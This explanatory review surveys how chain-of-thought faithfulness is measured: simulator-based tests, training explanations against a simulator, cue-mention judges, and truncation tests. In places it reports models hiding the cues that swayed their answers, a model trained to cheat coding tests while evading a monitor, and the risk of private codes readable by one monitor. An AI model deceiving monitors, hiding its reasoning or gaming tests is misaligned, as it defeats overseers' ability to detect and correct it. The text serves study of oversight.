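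Interviews in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) suggest some reasons people read the same chain of thought differently. Some participants first judged whether the model's plan was reasonable, some looked for key assumptions and results, and others looked for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. Long chains of thought overwhelmed participants, who also had trouble following self-corrections and abrupt jumps. They checked steps against their own knowledge or searched the web. A study that gives people only the text and doesn't let them look anything up may therefore underestimate what they could learn from it in practice.

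### Agreement on a narrower task

People and models agree more when they only have to compare texts. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, tested explanations of news summaries and medical advice. An explanation can help a reader predict what a summary will include, though not its exact wording. For example, if the model explains that a summary should include the key event, a reader can expect its summary of an article about the Paris Olympics opening ceremony to mention the ceremony.

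GPT-4 Turbo broke each explanation into separate points. Annotators checked whether those points appeared in a new article or medical question, and whether the target model's output included the points the explanation implied. Precision is the share of these implied points that appear in the output.

For news summaries, the average kappa was 0.54 between two people and 0.61 between a person and GPT-4 Turbo. For medical advice, the averages were 0.74 and 0.65. These averages are rough, because each task had only three student annotators, and agreement between pairs of them on the news summaries ranged from 0.35 to 0.71. The results suggest that a model can replace people in checking whether a text contains something, but the annotators didn't have to predict anything, so the results don't show that the model draws the same conclusions from an explanation as people do.

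High agreement at this stage can also hide earlier errors. GPT-4 Turbo broke down 96% of the news explanations correctly but only 57% of the medical ones. In one case, it listed "possible heat-induced asthma" as a symptom when the explanation had suggested it as a cause. Even if a person and a model agreed perfectly about whether that point appears in a new text, the resulting score would still be wrong.

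The human and automated evaluations both found that models explain their news summaries more accurately than their medical advice, but they disagreed on a finer comparison. With human annotators, explanations that GPT-4 Turbo wrote after summarizing the news were more precise than its chains of thought, at 0.89 against 0.81. In the automated evaluation of GPT-4, the chains of thought were more precise, at 0.84 against 0.78. The human evaluation covered only 15 explanations of each kind, so the disagreement may be due to chance, but it gives no support for using automated scores to settle small differences.

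### Simulators from the target model's own family

A simulator may also read explanations from related models differently. Mayne and colleagues checked for this because earlier research found that language models used as judges favour their own writing. Gemma 3 27B seemed to favour Gemma models, but the two OpenAI simulators showed no preference for the GPT-5 models, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the Gemini 3 models relatively low scores.

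These results don't suggest that simulators generally gain more from explanations by models in their own family, and a family relationship could raise or lower the score. A related simulator may be better at interpreting the target's style of explanation, which would increase its gain. But it may also be better at predicting the target without an explanation, because it tends to give the same answers itself, and the explanation would then improve its predictions less.

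The researchers judged these effects by looking at graphs of the scores and described any bias as marginal. A more exact test would compare each simulator with the others:

family effect = (own simulator's score for the family − its score for other models) − (other simulators' score for the family − their score for other models)

Suppose Gemma explanations have an average NSG of 40% with a Gemma simulator and all other explanations average 33%, a gap of 7 points. With the remaining simulators, the averages are 35% and 32%. Gemma explanations score 3 points higher even with unrelated simulators, so only the other 4 points of the gap would be a family effect.

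Mayne and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging over five simulators and, when they swapped explanations between models, leaving out related models. Chen and colleagues had no such protection on the preference data, where GPT-4 predicted both its own answers and GPT-3.5's. GPT-4's explanations scored 6.5 points higher than GPT-3.5's on that data and 5.5 points higher on StrategyQA, where people were the simulators. The similar gaps give no sign that GPT-4's explanations gained much from having GPT-4 as the simulator, but the datasets differ too much to rule this out.

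Some researchers deliberately use a simulator that closely resembles the target model. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the simulator has the same architecture as the target model and learns to predict its answers from explanations. The paper uses the improvement in these predictions to estimate how useful the explanations are to people, on the grounds that such scores correlate with people's ratings of usefulness. But in Hase and Bansal's study, students' ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it helped them. A correlation with ratings is therefore weak evidence that the simulator learns what people would learn.

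### When the simulator is abler than the intended reader

If a simulator more capable than a person predicts well from an explanation, the person may still be unable to. The simulator's accuracy shows that a reader with its knowledge can make good predictions, but it probably overestimates how well someone who knows less would do. A failure can be more informative, because if a strong simulator follows the explanation correctly and still predicts wrongly, a person who follows it correctly probably will too.

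The simulator's gain from an explanation is harder to apply to people, because a more capable reader can gain either less or more than a less capable one. A simulator that already knows how abnormal ECGs relate to heart disease may gain nothing from an explanation that would help a patient. It might also gain a lot from a long technical explanation that wouldn't help the patient at all.

Researchers could instead ask a strong model to judge explanations as a less able reader would. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a "typical, unaided human" as the reader and assumes that this person gave the model its task. Its rubric covers whether the reader can follow the chain of thought and reach the model's answer from it without further reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish a similar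 score, from 0 to 4, for whether someone with the user's language abilities can follow the reasoning without outside help. A language model calibrated against human ratings would assign the score.

These proposals specify the intended reader, but they measure whether people can follow a text rather than what they would predict from it. The volunteers in Hong and Roth's study were confident after reading GPT-4's explanations but wrongly predicted more than a third of its answers. To make a model simulate such readers, researchers would have to calibrate it against people's predictions, including the wrong ones.

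The intended reader may also be another model, such as one that monitors chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. In that case the simulator need not be limited to what a person would understand, and the most relevant simulator is the monitoring model itself.

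## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy its simulator?

In the tests described so far, the simulator only scores explanations. Counterfactual Simulation Training (CST), which Hase and Potts introduced in February 2026, also uses the simulator's predictions to train the target model. When the simulator predicts correctly from a chain of thought, training makes the target model more likely to reason that way. This may make explanations more faithful, but it may also fit them to one particular simulator.

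### How the training works

The training has five steps. The researchers do the first one once and repeat the other four for up to six rounds.

1. They make pairs of questions. Either the original contains a cue and the counterfactual doesn't, or a language model writes a related question.
2. The target model answers both questions. It writes one chain of thought for each question with a cue and 16 for each original that has a related question.
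3. The simulator uses the chain of thought to predict the answer to the counterfactual. If it is right, the chain of thought counts as faithful.
4. If no chain of thought passes, an untrained copy of the target model rewrites one. The simulator tests each rewrite, and the first that leads to a correct prediction becomes a good example. After ten failures, the question has no good example.
5. The target model learns to imitate the good examples and avoid the bad ones.

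For each question, leaving out a small constant, the quantity that training reduces is

loss = −R × log p(good) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − p(bad))

Here p(good) and p(bad) are the probabilities that the target model assigns to the good and bad examples, each of which includes both reasoning and an answer. The weight R depends on a second simulator that sees the original answer but no chain of thought. R is 5 if adding the chain of thought turns this simulator's wrong prediction into a right one, or the reverse. These examples get the most weight because they show that the reasoning affected the prediction.

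This weighting can also change the target model's behaviour. The answer-only simulator is usually wrong when a cue changed the target model's answer, so the heavily weighted examples teach the target model to follow cues as well as to admit their influence. Hase and Potts chose a weight of 5 because it kept the cues' influence roughly constant in large models, and they warn that a higher weight can increase that influence.

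The rewriting instructions for cues are close to a script, in which the model first argues for the answer it gives without the cue and then says it is changing its answer because of the cue. In one legal question, the prompt says a Stanford professor favours option B. After training, Qwen3-235B argued for A and then wrote that it would defer to the professor. A simulator that reads this only has to predict A for the question without the cue.

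### Large gains on cue tests

In their main experiments, Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-120b with Qwen3-235B as the simulator. They used SNLI, a set of law questions and two sets of ethics questions, and reduced every question to two options. G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points on cue tests and by 35 points on MMLU. The answer-only simulator's scores hardly changed, so the improvement came from the chains of thought.

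On SNLI, recall rose from 12% to 87%, while the false positive rate stayed below 3%. These rates imply that G-mean rose by at least 57 points, which is outside the reported range, so the rates may come from a different set of runs.

After the researchers trained the smaller gpt-oss-20b on MMLU questions with cues, its G-mean also rose by 28 to 47 points on three other datasets. Describing the test to Qwen3-235B in the prompt, without training it, raised its G-mean by 11 points, while CST raised it by 36.

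CST helped much less with cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment that marks an option as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's G-mean rose from 53% to 57% on these cues, compared with 34% to 72% on cues that favour an answer. The researchers had trained it on the same four opposing cues that they tested, but although it learned the training questions perfectly, it could not do the same on new ones. The researchers suggest this may be because language models are known to struggle with negation.

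### Small gains on general counterfactuals

On related questions, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. *Would this change your answer?* cites the contrast with the 35-point gain as evidence that cue tests may overstate how well a method works in general.

The two numbers are on different scales, though, because the larger one is a G-mean. Suppose cues change 35% of answers, as the training cues did on MMLU. If recall rises from 12% to 87% and false alarms stay constant, accuracy rises by 0.35 × 75, or about 26 points. With the test cues, which changed 16% of answers, accuracy would rise by 12 points. The gap between the two kinds of test is still large, but comparing the raw figures of 35 and 2 overstates it.

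Related questions are harder partly because the target model isn't told what its explanation will have to cover. Hase and Potts showed this by moving the cue from the original question to the counterfactual. The target model then had to describe how it would respond to a cue it hadn't seen. It had to guess which of the six cues would appear, and a chain of thought about the wrong one was useless to the simulator.

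Training can raise a simulator's accuracy without improving the explanations. Suppose the simulator's accuracy with the chain of thought rises from 74% to 77%, while the answer-only simulator's accuracy rises from 72% to 75%. The chain of thought adds 2 points both before and after training, so the whole 3-point gain comes from the model's answers becoming easier to predict.

Something like this happened on two of the four datasets, ETHICS-commonsense and the law questions. On the other two, the chain of thought's advantage over the original answer alone grew, from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 points on ETHICS-justice. On MMLU, neither simulator became more accurate. Without the answer-only simulator, Hase and Potts would have credited the reasoning with improvements that came from more consistent answers.

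In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) separate the two effects by training explanations and behaviour independently. The explanations are short rules in which Llama-3.1-8B describes the requests it will refuse. A Gemini model then predicts Llama's refusals with and without the rules. When training changed only the rules, NSG rose from −9% to 81%. When it changed only the behaviour, NSG was −29%, even though the model became much safer. Making a model behave more consistently therefore doesn't necessarily make its explanations more informative.

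### The simulator helps choose the test questions

Hase and Potts generate up to ten related questions for each original and look for one where the simulator and the target model disagree about the correct answer. This is meant to stop the simulator from succeeding by solving the task itself, because its own answer would be the wrong prediction.

But the selection creates a new shortcut. If there are only two options and the simulator's own answer always differs from the target model's, the simulator can get every prediction right by reversing its answer. The prompt also encourages this by warning against simply predicting the correct answer.

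The simulator doesn't seem to have exploited this fully, but it did surprisingly well. Hase and Potts give 75% as a typical accuracy with untrained chains of thought, and on two datasets the answer-only simulator was 1.5 points behind. Either many questions without a disagreement stayed in the test, or the simulator often predicted an answer other than the one it would give. The first explanation holds at least partly for MMLU, where disagreements were hard to find and the answer-only simulator started with a higher score.

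Selecting for disagreement also favours questions that the target model answers at random. Suppose the target has a stable answer to 900 of 1,000 questions and guesses on the other 100. If the simulator disagrees with 10% of the stable answers and half of the guesses, the test will contain 90 stable answers and 50 guesses. The share of guesses rises from 10% to 36%, and no explanation can make the guesses predictable. Hase and Potts noticed that models were often uncertain about these related questions, and reduced the noise by taking the majority of three answers.

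A different simulator would disagree with the target model on different questions, so it would produce a different test. Giving both simulators the same questions isn't entirely fair either if the questions were selected using only one of them. The other may already agree with the target model on many of those questions, which would raise its baseline and leave less room for the explanations to improve its predictions.

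### Does the training fit one simulator's reading habits?

CST rewards any wording that leads its simulator to the right prediction. Anwar and colleagues note that rewarding a fixed monitor's accuracy is equivalent to maximizing the information that monitor can use. Such a reward doesn't ensure that another reader can use the same information.

Rewriting an explanation until the simulator succeeds makes it more likely that the final version succeeded through its wording rather than through added information. Suppose each rewrite adds no information but has a 10% chance of changing the simulator's prediction through its wording alone. The chance that at least one of ten rewrites succeeds is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The observed success rate on related questions reached 70% to 80% after ten attempts, so a high success rate is weak evidence that the rewrites are more informative.

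One of the SNLI examples is hard to interpret for this reason. The question is whether a man with a backpack who is looking at white objects on the ground must be hiking. gpt-oss-120b answered no both before and after training. Its explanation before training was that he might be on a street, and its explanation afterward was that he could just be standing there. The counterfactual puts him on a mountain trail, and the simulator correctly predicted another no only when given the second explanation.

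Hase and Potts consider the second reason more general, since a man on a trail can't be on a street but can still be standing. That is plausible, but both explanations include the claim that he isn't necessarily hiking, and another simulator might have predicted "no" from either.

The concern is weaker for cue tests because the trained chains of thought often state outright what the model would answer without the cue, and almost any competent reader could use that statement.

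CST works with more than one simulator. Hase and Potts also used DeepSeek-V3, with and without letting it reason before predicting. When training included rewriting, the simulator's reasoning made no meaningful difference by the end. When the target model learned only from its own attempts, a simulator that reasoned gave the best results, and most of the others gave very weak ones. Hase and Potts do not report scoring the trained model with a simulator that had no part in the training.

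### Evidence from readers not used in training

In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a test. They trained models to say when information or pressure added to the prompt had influenced them. In one version, a Qwen3.5-122B judge provided the reward, and three other models served as monitors. The table shows the improvement on a 100-point score that combines detecting the influence with avoiding false alarms.

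| Target model | Qwen3-32B monitor | Llama 3.3 70B monitor | gpt-oss-120b monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.8 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.5 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 20.4 | 9.2 | 30.5 |

All nine scores improved, so the training did not fit the model only to its own judge. The judge was a Qwen model, yet the Qwen monitor never showed the largest improvement. But Mistral's improvement was more than three times as large with one monitor as with another. These monitors checked for an openly stated influence, as in a cue test, so the results provide less evidence about related questions.

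In Self-CTRL, copies of Llama judged the rules during training, but the rules also helped Gemini, a model from another developer. When Pres and colleagues trained only the behaviour, however, it matched the rules better according to Llama than according to Gemini. They attribute this to vague rules, which different models interpret differently. In an extreme case, a model might always give "be safe" as its principle, which can satisfy a judge without helping anyone predict what the model will refuse.

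Research on training AI agents with simulated users offers clearer evidence of overfitting. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent trained with a nearly deterministic simulated user earned high rewards while its actual competence declined. Making the simulated user's replies more random prevented this. CST's simulator is also nearly deterministic, since it normally gives its most likely answer and Hase and Potts take the majority of three.

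Deliberate evasion is a more serious version of the problem. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained a small model to pass visible coding tests while evading a monitor, which then caught only 1.4% of its cheating. CST rewards correct predictions, so it gives a model no incentive to evade its simulator, but the model could still develop a private code that only that simulator responds to. *Monitorability Is Trainable* proposes a training method that uses no feedback from a monitor and discourages private codes by penalizing changes in what a given chain of thought leads the model to do. This method raised detection of the remaining cheating to 37.4%.

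### An experiment that could settle it

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) uses different judge models for training and testing, which is a good start. But a lower score from a new simulator doesn't prove overfitting, because simulators differ in how much they gain from any explanation. For example, the trained explanations in *Would this change your answer?* hurt strong simulators even though no simulator's predictions were used as the reward.

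A better experiment would train two copies of the target model, one with simulator A and one with simulator B, and have both simulators score both copies. The questions should be the same throughout, and neither simulator should help choose them. The table gives invented simulatability gains, each measured against the scoring simulator's answer-only baseline.

| Copy of the target model | Gain for simulator A | Gain for simulator B |
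|---|---|---|
| Trained with A | 8 points | 3 points |
| Trained with B | 5 points | 6 points |

If simulators A and B each gained 3 points more from the copy trained with them than from the other copy, that would be evidence that the copies had fitted their explanations to their own simulators. If each simulator gained equally from both copies, the training would have produced explanations that work equally well for both simulators. The simulators could still share a habit that people don't have, so the experiment would also need human readers.

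Hase and colleagues raised this possibility in 2020, when they trained a model's explanations together with a simulator. They warned that such training might increase "pragmatic drift", the difference between what people and models take from the same text. Even without such training, people were better at predicting people's answers and models were better at predicting models' answers, by an average of 12.8 points. If CST widens that difference, its scores could rise while people learn no more from the explanations.

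## Do other faithfulness tests avoid dependence on a second model?

Some tests avoid a second reader by cutting short or altering the chain of thought and checking whether the target model's answer changes. This shows whether the text affects the answer, but not whether a reader could learn from it how the model behaves. Cue-mention tests still need a judge to read the chain of thought and decide whether it cites a planted cue as an influence on the answer, so their results depend on the judge much as a simulation score depends on the simulator.

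| Test | Who reads the reasoning | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual simulation | A simulator | Predict the target model's answer to a changed question |
| Cue mention | A judge | Decide whether the reasoning admits that the cue influenced the answer |
| Comparison with a known cause | A judge | Decide whether the explanation names that cause |
| Cut or altered reasoning | The target model | Answer on the basis of the changed text |

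### How much cue-mention rates depend on the judge

In a cue-mention test, researchers add a cue that suggests an answer, keep the cases where the model switched to that answer, and count how often the chain of thought mentions the cue's influence. An early example is Turpin and colleagues' 2023 experiment, in which the correct option always had the same letter. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reported a rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

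Young (2026) tested how much such figures depend on the method of judging in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*. Young collected 10,276 chains of thought from 12 open-weight models, all from cases where a cue had changed the answer, and classified each in three ways. A text search for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found an admission in 74.4% of cases. The rate rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language models voted on the cases the search had missed. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the cue was a reason for the answer and not just mentioned in passing, found an admission in 69.7%.

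For DeepSeek-R1, the search and panel together gave 94.8% and Sonnet gave 74.8%. The earlier figure of 39% came from different prompts and a different version of the model, so the choice of judge explains only part of that gap.

The disagreement was concentrated in certain cues. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was close to zero for two of the five.

| Cue | Search and panel | Sonnet 4 | Kappa |
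|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata containing the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Improperly obtained answer | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Grading code containing the answer | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

With the opinion cue, the search and panel found an admission in 883 cases where Sonnet did not, and the reverse happened only twice. In a typical case, the model writes that a professor suggested B and that its own analysis of the chemistry also leads to B. The text search counts this as an admission because the model mentions the professor, but Sonnet doesn't because the model gives its analysis as the reason for choosing B.

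Young considers both readings defensible, but Sonnet's is better for finding out what determined the answer. The model gave a different answer without the cue, so crediting the answer to the model's own analysis is misleading. Hase and Potts avoid having to choose between the readings by scoring cue tests with predictions. A simulator that relied on the analysis would wrongly predict B again without the cue.

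The choice of judge also changes the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 with the search and panel as judge (98.9%) and seventh with Sonnet (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two judges was 0.67, about the same as the average of 0.69 between pairs of simulators in Mayne and colleagues' study. With only 12 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90, so this is weak evidence that rankings from the two kinds of test are equally stable, and no evidence that cue-mention rankings are more stable.

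### Different judges looking for the same thing

Young's methods differ both in the reader and in what counts as an admission. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, come closer to isolating the effect of the reader. They labelled by hand 100 chains of thought from cases where a cue had changed the answer, and found that 16 included a statement that the cue had influenced the answer. Two judge models then checked the same 100 texts for such statements. The counts below follow from the judges' published error rates.

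| Judge | Admissions reported | Correct | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 14 | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 4 | 12 |

GPT-4o was right in 87 cases and gpt-oss-20b in 80, while a judge that never found an admission would have been right in 84. Although gpt-oss-20b was less accurate than GPT-4o, its estimate of the admission rate was closer to the true rate (14%, compared with 16%), because its false alarms happened to offset most of the admissions it missed. An accurate overall rate is therefore poor evidence that a judge can recognize admissions.

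A judge's false alarms matter more when researchers sample repeatedly. In the same study, Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of several cue-following responses would admit the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, this chance was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B with 16 responses. They take this as evidence that when a model doesn't mention a cue, its account is often just incomplete.

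But the judge, gpt-oss-20b, had wrongly reported an admission in 9 (about 11%) of the 84 hand-labelled texts that contained none. If it made such errors independently, it would report at least one admission in 16 responses about 84% of the time (1 − 0.89¹⁶), even if there were none. Its errors on similar responses are probably correlated, which would lower that figure. The rate also hardly rose for most models with the two other cues, so false alarms can't be that common everywhere. Still, the result for the professor cue needs checking with a better judge.

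*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compares two newer judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna. The measured rates still depended on the judge, and to some extent so did the ranking of models.

Judges may be particularly bad at noticing what a text leaves out. In *C2-Faith* (2026), researchers planted logical errors in some chains of thought and deleted steps from others, so they knew where each flaw was. The judges consistently overrated the completeness of reasoning with missing steps. They were also much worse at locating an error than at detecting one, and the best judge on one task was not necessarily the best on another.

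Readers sometimes disagree because they have different information. For *SpatialChain* (2026), six people and a judge model rated reasoning about the spatial relations in images. On faithfulness, the judge agreed with individual people slightly more than the people agreed with each other (0.488 against 0.443). But in 56 cases the judge gave a low score and the people gave a high one. The judge was checking the reasoning against annotated relations between the objects, while the people had only the image and found the reasoning sensible. The researchers don't regard either side as mistaken.

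### Admitting every cue

The usual cue-mention test includes only answers that the cue changed, so a model whose explanations credit the cue whether or not it changed the answer would get a perfect score, even from a perfect judge.

This can happen in practice. *Would this change your answer?* asked Claude Opus 4.8 to explain other models' verdicts on moral dilemmas in which the user had given an opinion. Opus said every time that the user's opinion had influenced the verdict, even when it had made no difference. These explanations would have scored 100% on a test limited to changed answers, although they contained no information about when the opinion mattered. They would have scored zero on Hase and Potts's G-mean, because it also counts false alarms.

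### Judging open-ended explanations

When a test plants a cue, the judge can check the explanation for that specific cue. The CHIVE pipeline instead finds causes by experiment in ordinary conversations, where an explanation can come close to the cause without quite naming it. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a function because its inputs were named "max" and "min". If an explanation blames "confusing code", the judge has to decide whether that is close enough to count as naming the cause.

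The CHIVE researchers tried using a model to judge explanations directly and found its judgments unreliable for this reason. They also found that untrained models often wrote longer explanations with more guesses, which can inflate any score that counts how many of the true causes an explanation mentions. Suppose one explanation names only the real cause, and another lists it among six possibilities. Both score 100%, but five of the six guesses in the longer one are wrong.

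A test that uses a simulator would be harder to pass this way. If the simulator treated all six guesses as true, it would predict that six different edits change the behaviour, and five of those predictions would be wrong. A capable simulator might work out which guess is right, but then its correct prediction would come partly from its own knowledge rather than from the explanation.

### Cutting or altering the reasoning

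Researchers can avoid these problems of interpretation by intervening on the text itself. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues introduced four such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*:

- **Early answering:** cut the reasoning short and have the model answer at once.
- **Adding mistakes:** insert an error and let the model continue from there.
- **Filler tokens:** replace the reasoning with dots.
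- **Paraphrasing:** reword the reasoning and let the model continue.

If the answer stays the same after the first three changes, the model apparently didn't need the reasoning. With paraphrasing, a changed answer is the bad sign, because it suggests the model relied on the exact wording rather than the meaning.

Later versions measure changes in probability, which can reveal an effect even when the answer stays the same. *LIFT* (2025) gives this formula for early answering:

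effect of step i onward = log p(answer | question, all steps) − log p(answer | question, steps before i)

Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 90% after the full reasoning and 30% when the researchers cut the reasoning before step 3. The effect is ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If the probability before step 3 was 88%, the effect is only 0.02, because step 3 and the steps after it hardly changed the probability.

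*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) develops the idea of adding mistakes to a model's reasoning by measuring whether the model's later text follows from them. A model might do badly without its reasoning but still ignore an error in it, so needing the reasoning and following it are separate properties.

These tests need no simulator, but they still depend on how the target model responds to altered text, and that response may have little to do with its original reasoning. For example, the model's answer may change only because a sentence that breaks off halfway, or a row of dots, is unlike its normal input.

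The position of the answer also matters. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that models are most sensitive to changes in the part of the reasoning that states the answer. When the stated answer conflicted with a correct calculation in the reasoning, models tended to follow the stated answer. If a chain of thought ends with "so the answer is 12" and a researcher changes 12 to 15, the model may answer 15 by copying the last line. The researcher could then wrongly conclude that the model used the rest of the reasoning.

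### Testing the tests

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, checked several of these tests on explanations whose faithfulness they controlled. In one task, they gave a model a false fact, such as that Rihanna is a researcher, and asked whether she is a singer. The model should answer no, and the faithful explanation is that she is a researcher. They paired this explanation with one that would be faithful only for a model given a different false fact, such as that she is a lawyer. A good test should score the faithful explanation higher, which guessing would do half the time.

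On these fact questions, the filler-token test picked the faithful explanation 82% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B but only 28% for Gemma 2 9B. None of the tests beat chance for both models on all four tasks. The models may not have adopted some of the false facts, especially in a task about capital cities, so some labels may be wrong.

Simulatability did far worse, picking the faithful explanation less than 8% of the time on every task, probably because the researchers counted ties as failures. Both explanations imply that Rihanna isn't a singer, so a simulator predicts "no" from either one. The filler-token test's result for Qwen also fell, from 82% to below 1%, when the researchers scored it only by whether the answer changed.

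The simulator in this comparison predicted the answer to the original question. A counterfactual question such as "Is Rihanna a lawyer?" could separate the two explanations, because only one of them implies that the answer is yes. The poor result is therefore more a reason to use counterfactual questions than to give up simulators.

### When the tests disagree

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava applied a cue-mention test and the filler-token test to the same chains of thought. One cue was a black square that marked the correct option in four worked examples. In the question itself, it marked an option other than the one the model had chosen without the cue. On OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, Qwen3-32B switched to the marked option in 65 cases. The judge found no acknowledgement of the cue in any of them, so the reasoning failed the cue-mention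 test every time. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with dots, the answer changed in 47 of the 65 cases (72%), which counts as passing the filler-token test.

Both results can be right. The square may have changed the reasoning, which then changed the answer. To test for this, Zaman and Srivastava removed the cue from the question but gave the model the reasoning it had written when the cue was there:

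indirect effect = p(suggested answer | question without cue, reasoning written with cue) − p(suggested answer | question without cue, reasoning written without cue)

When the cue was a professor's opinion, this effect was clearly above zero for three smaller models on all three datasets, even though their reasoning never acknowledged the cue. In one example, a model stretched the idea of an electrical path to mean a physical path that had to stay clear. This argument helped produce the suggested answer but did not show why the model had made it. A simulator that took the argument at face value would predict the same answer without the cue.

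*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats necessity and completeness as separate properties. Reasoning is necessary if changing it changes the answer, and complete if it captures everything in the prompt that affected the answer. Qwen's reasoning was often necessary, but it was not complete.

The tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. In Chen and colleagues' study, the explanations that GPT-4 wrote after answering had about the same simulation precision as its chains of thought. Altering those explanations could not have changed the answers GPT-4 had already given, but readers could still use them to predict its other answers.

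One could try to settle such disagreements with human labels. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models as faithful or unfaithful, then compared eleven methods of detecting the unfaithful ones. Their main measure, F1, is higher when a method finds more of the unfaithful chains and raises fewer false alarms. Averaged over the 16 combinations of model and dataset, the best judge method scored 62, compared with 45 for adding mistakes, 41 for early answering and 32 for random guessing.

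This comparison favours judges, because the experts also worked from the text. They couldn't observe what had determined the answer, so they looked for signs of unfaithfulness, most often skipped steps. A judge can look for the same signs, but a test that alters the text will miss a skipped step if the remaining text still determines the answer. The experts also discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve, which made the labels more clear-cut than independent readings would be. The results show that judge models can read a chain of thought much as these experts did, but not that judges are better at finding out what caused the answer.

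## How can researchers check a simulator's reliability?

A simulator can agree with expert readers and still draw wrong conclusions about the target model. Researchers can check for such errors in several ways, each of which catches a different problem.

| Check | What it detects | What it misses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations of known quality | A simulator that ignores explanations or can't use them | Trouble with subtler explanations | A way to produce good and bad explanations |
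| Repeated sampling of the target | Errors due to the target's randomness | Whether the other errors come from the simulator or the explanation | Many answers to each counterfactual |
| Extra questions that the target gets wrong | A simulator that solves the task itself | Mistakes that the simulator and target share | Known correct answers |
| A leakage baseline | Gains that require no information about the target's reasoning | Faithful reasons that several models share | Substitute explanations |
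| Several simulators | Results that depend on one simulator | Errors common to all of them | More computing |
| Labelled cases | How often the simulator errs, and in which direction | Errors in the labels | People, or cases with a known cause |

### Explanations of known quality

Researchers can check a simulator most directly by giving it explanations they already know to be good or bad. Chen and colleagues did this by making a model defend the answer it had rejected, which lowered simulation precision by 45 points. Simulators that ignored the explanations and answered the questions themselves would probably have scored about the same with either kind of explanation, so the drop shows that they relied on the explanations.

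That result supports the procedure, but the readers were people, so it doesn't show that GPT-4, which Chen and colleagues used as the simulator on their other dataset, would have passed. An argument for the wrong answer is also an easy flaw to notice. A simulator could recognise which answer an explanation favours and still be poor at applying a more complicated reason to a new case.

*ALMANACS* used a target that the researchers had built, so they knew exactly how it worked. Each question in the benchmark describes a scenario with five replaceable phrases. The target gave each phrase a score, multiplied it by a weight, added the results and converted the total into a probability of answering yes. GPT-4 saw ten similar questions with the target's answers, then predicted the target's probability of answering yes to a new one.

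*ALMANACS* measures the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where y is the target's probability of yes and ŷ is the predicted one:

divergence = y log(y/ŷ) + (1 − y) log((1 − y)/(1 − ŷ))

A perfect prediction scores 0. With natural logarithms, predicting 70% when the true figure is 90% scores 0.12, and predicting 50% scores 0.37.

| Method of prediction | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 without an explanation | 0.54 |
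| Always predicting the average | 0.41 |
| Simple statistical model (logistic regression) | 0.35 |
| GPT-4 with a vague but correct explanation | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 with the exact weights and scores | 0.16 |

The vague explanation listed the phrases with the highest and lowest scores and said whether each phrase favoured yes or no. It improved GPT-4's predictions, and the exact weights improved them more. Even with the exact weights, the predictions couldn't be perfect, because the test questions contained some new phrases whose scores the explanation didn't give.

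This check matters because none of four kinds of explanation reliably helped GPT-4 predict two real language models. Since GPT-4 could use a correct explanation of the artificial target, the problem seems more likely to lie in the real models' explanations. But without explanations, its divergence on the real models was only 0.10 and 0.08, so it had far less room to improve than on the artificial target. Passing the check also didn't guarantee that GPT-4 would use every explanation a person could. On questions about hiring decisions, written rationales and lists of influential words helped people but not GPT-4.

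### Three conditions for a sound score

Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, proposed conditions that any simulatability score should meet. Their simulators predicted the target's answer to the same question that the explanation was about, so no explanation could help more than the target's answer itself. This gives three tests:

1. The target's answer, used as the explanation, should score higher than any other explanation.
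2. Rewording it should leave the score nearly unchanged, while changing its meaning should change the score.
3. Its score should be about the same whether the target was right or wrong.

Chan and colleagues applied these tests to small T5 simulators. On SNLI, a simulator pretrained on general text before it was trained on the target's answers gained only 9 points when it was given the target's answer, while one of the same design trained from scratch gained 55. The pretrained simulator probably gained little because it could already predict most answers from the question alone. Its gain also differed by 33 points between questions the target got right and questions it got wrong, compared with 2 points for the simulator trained from scratch.

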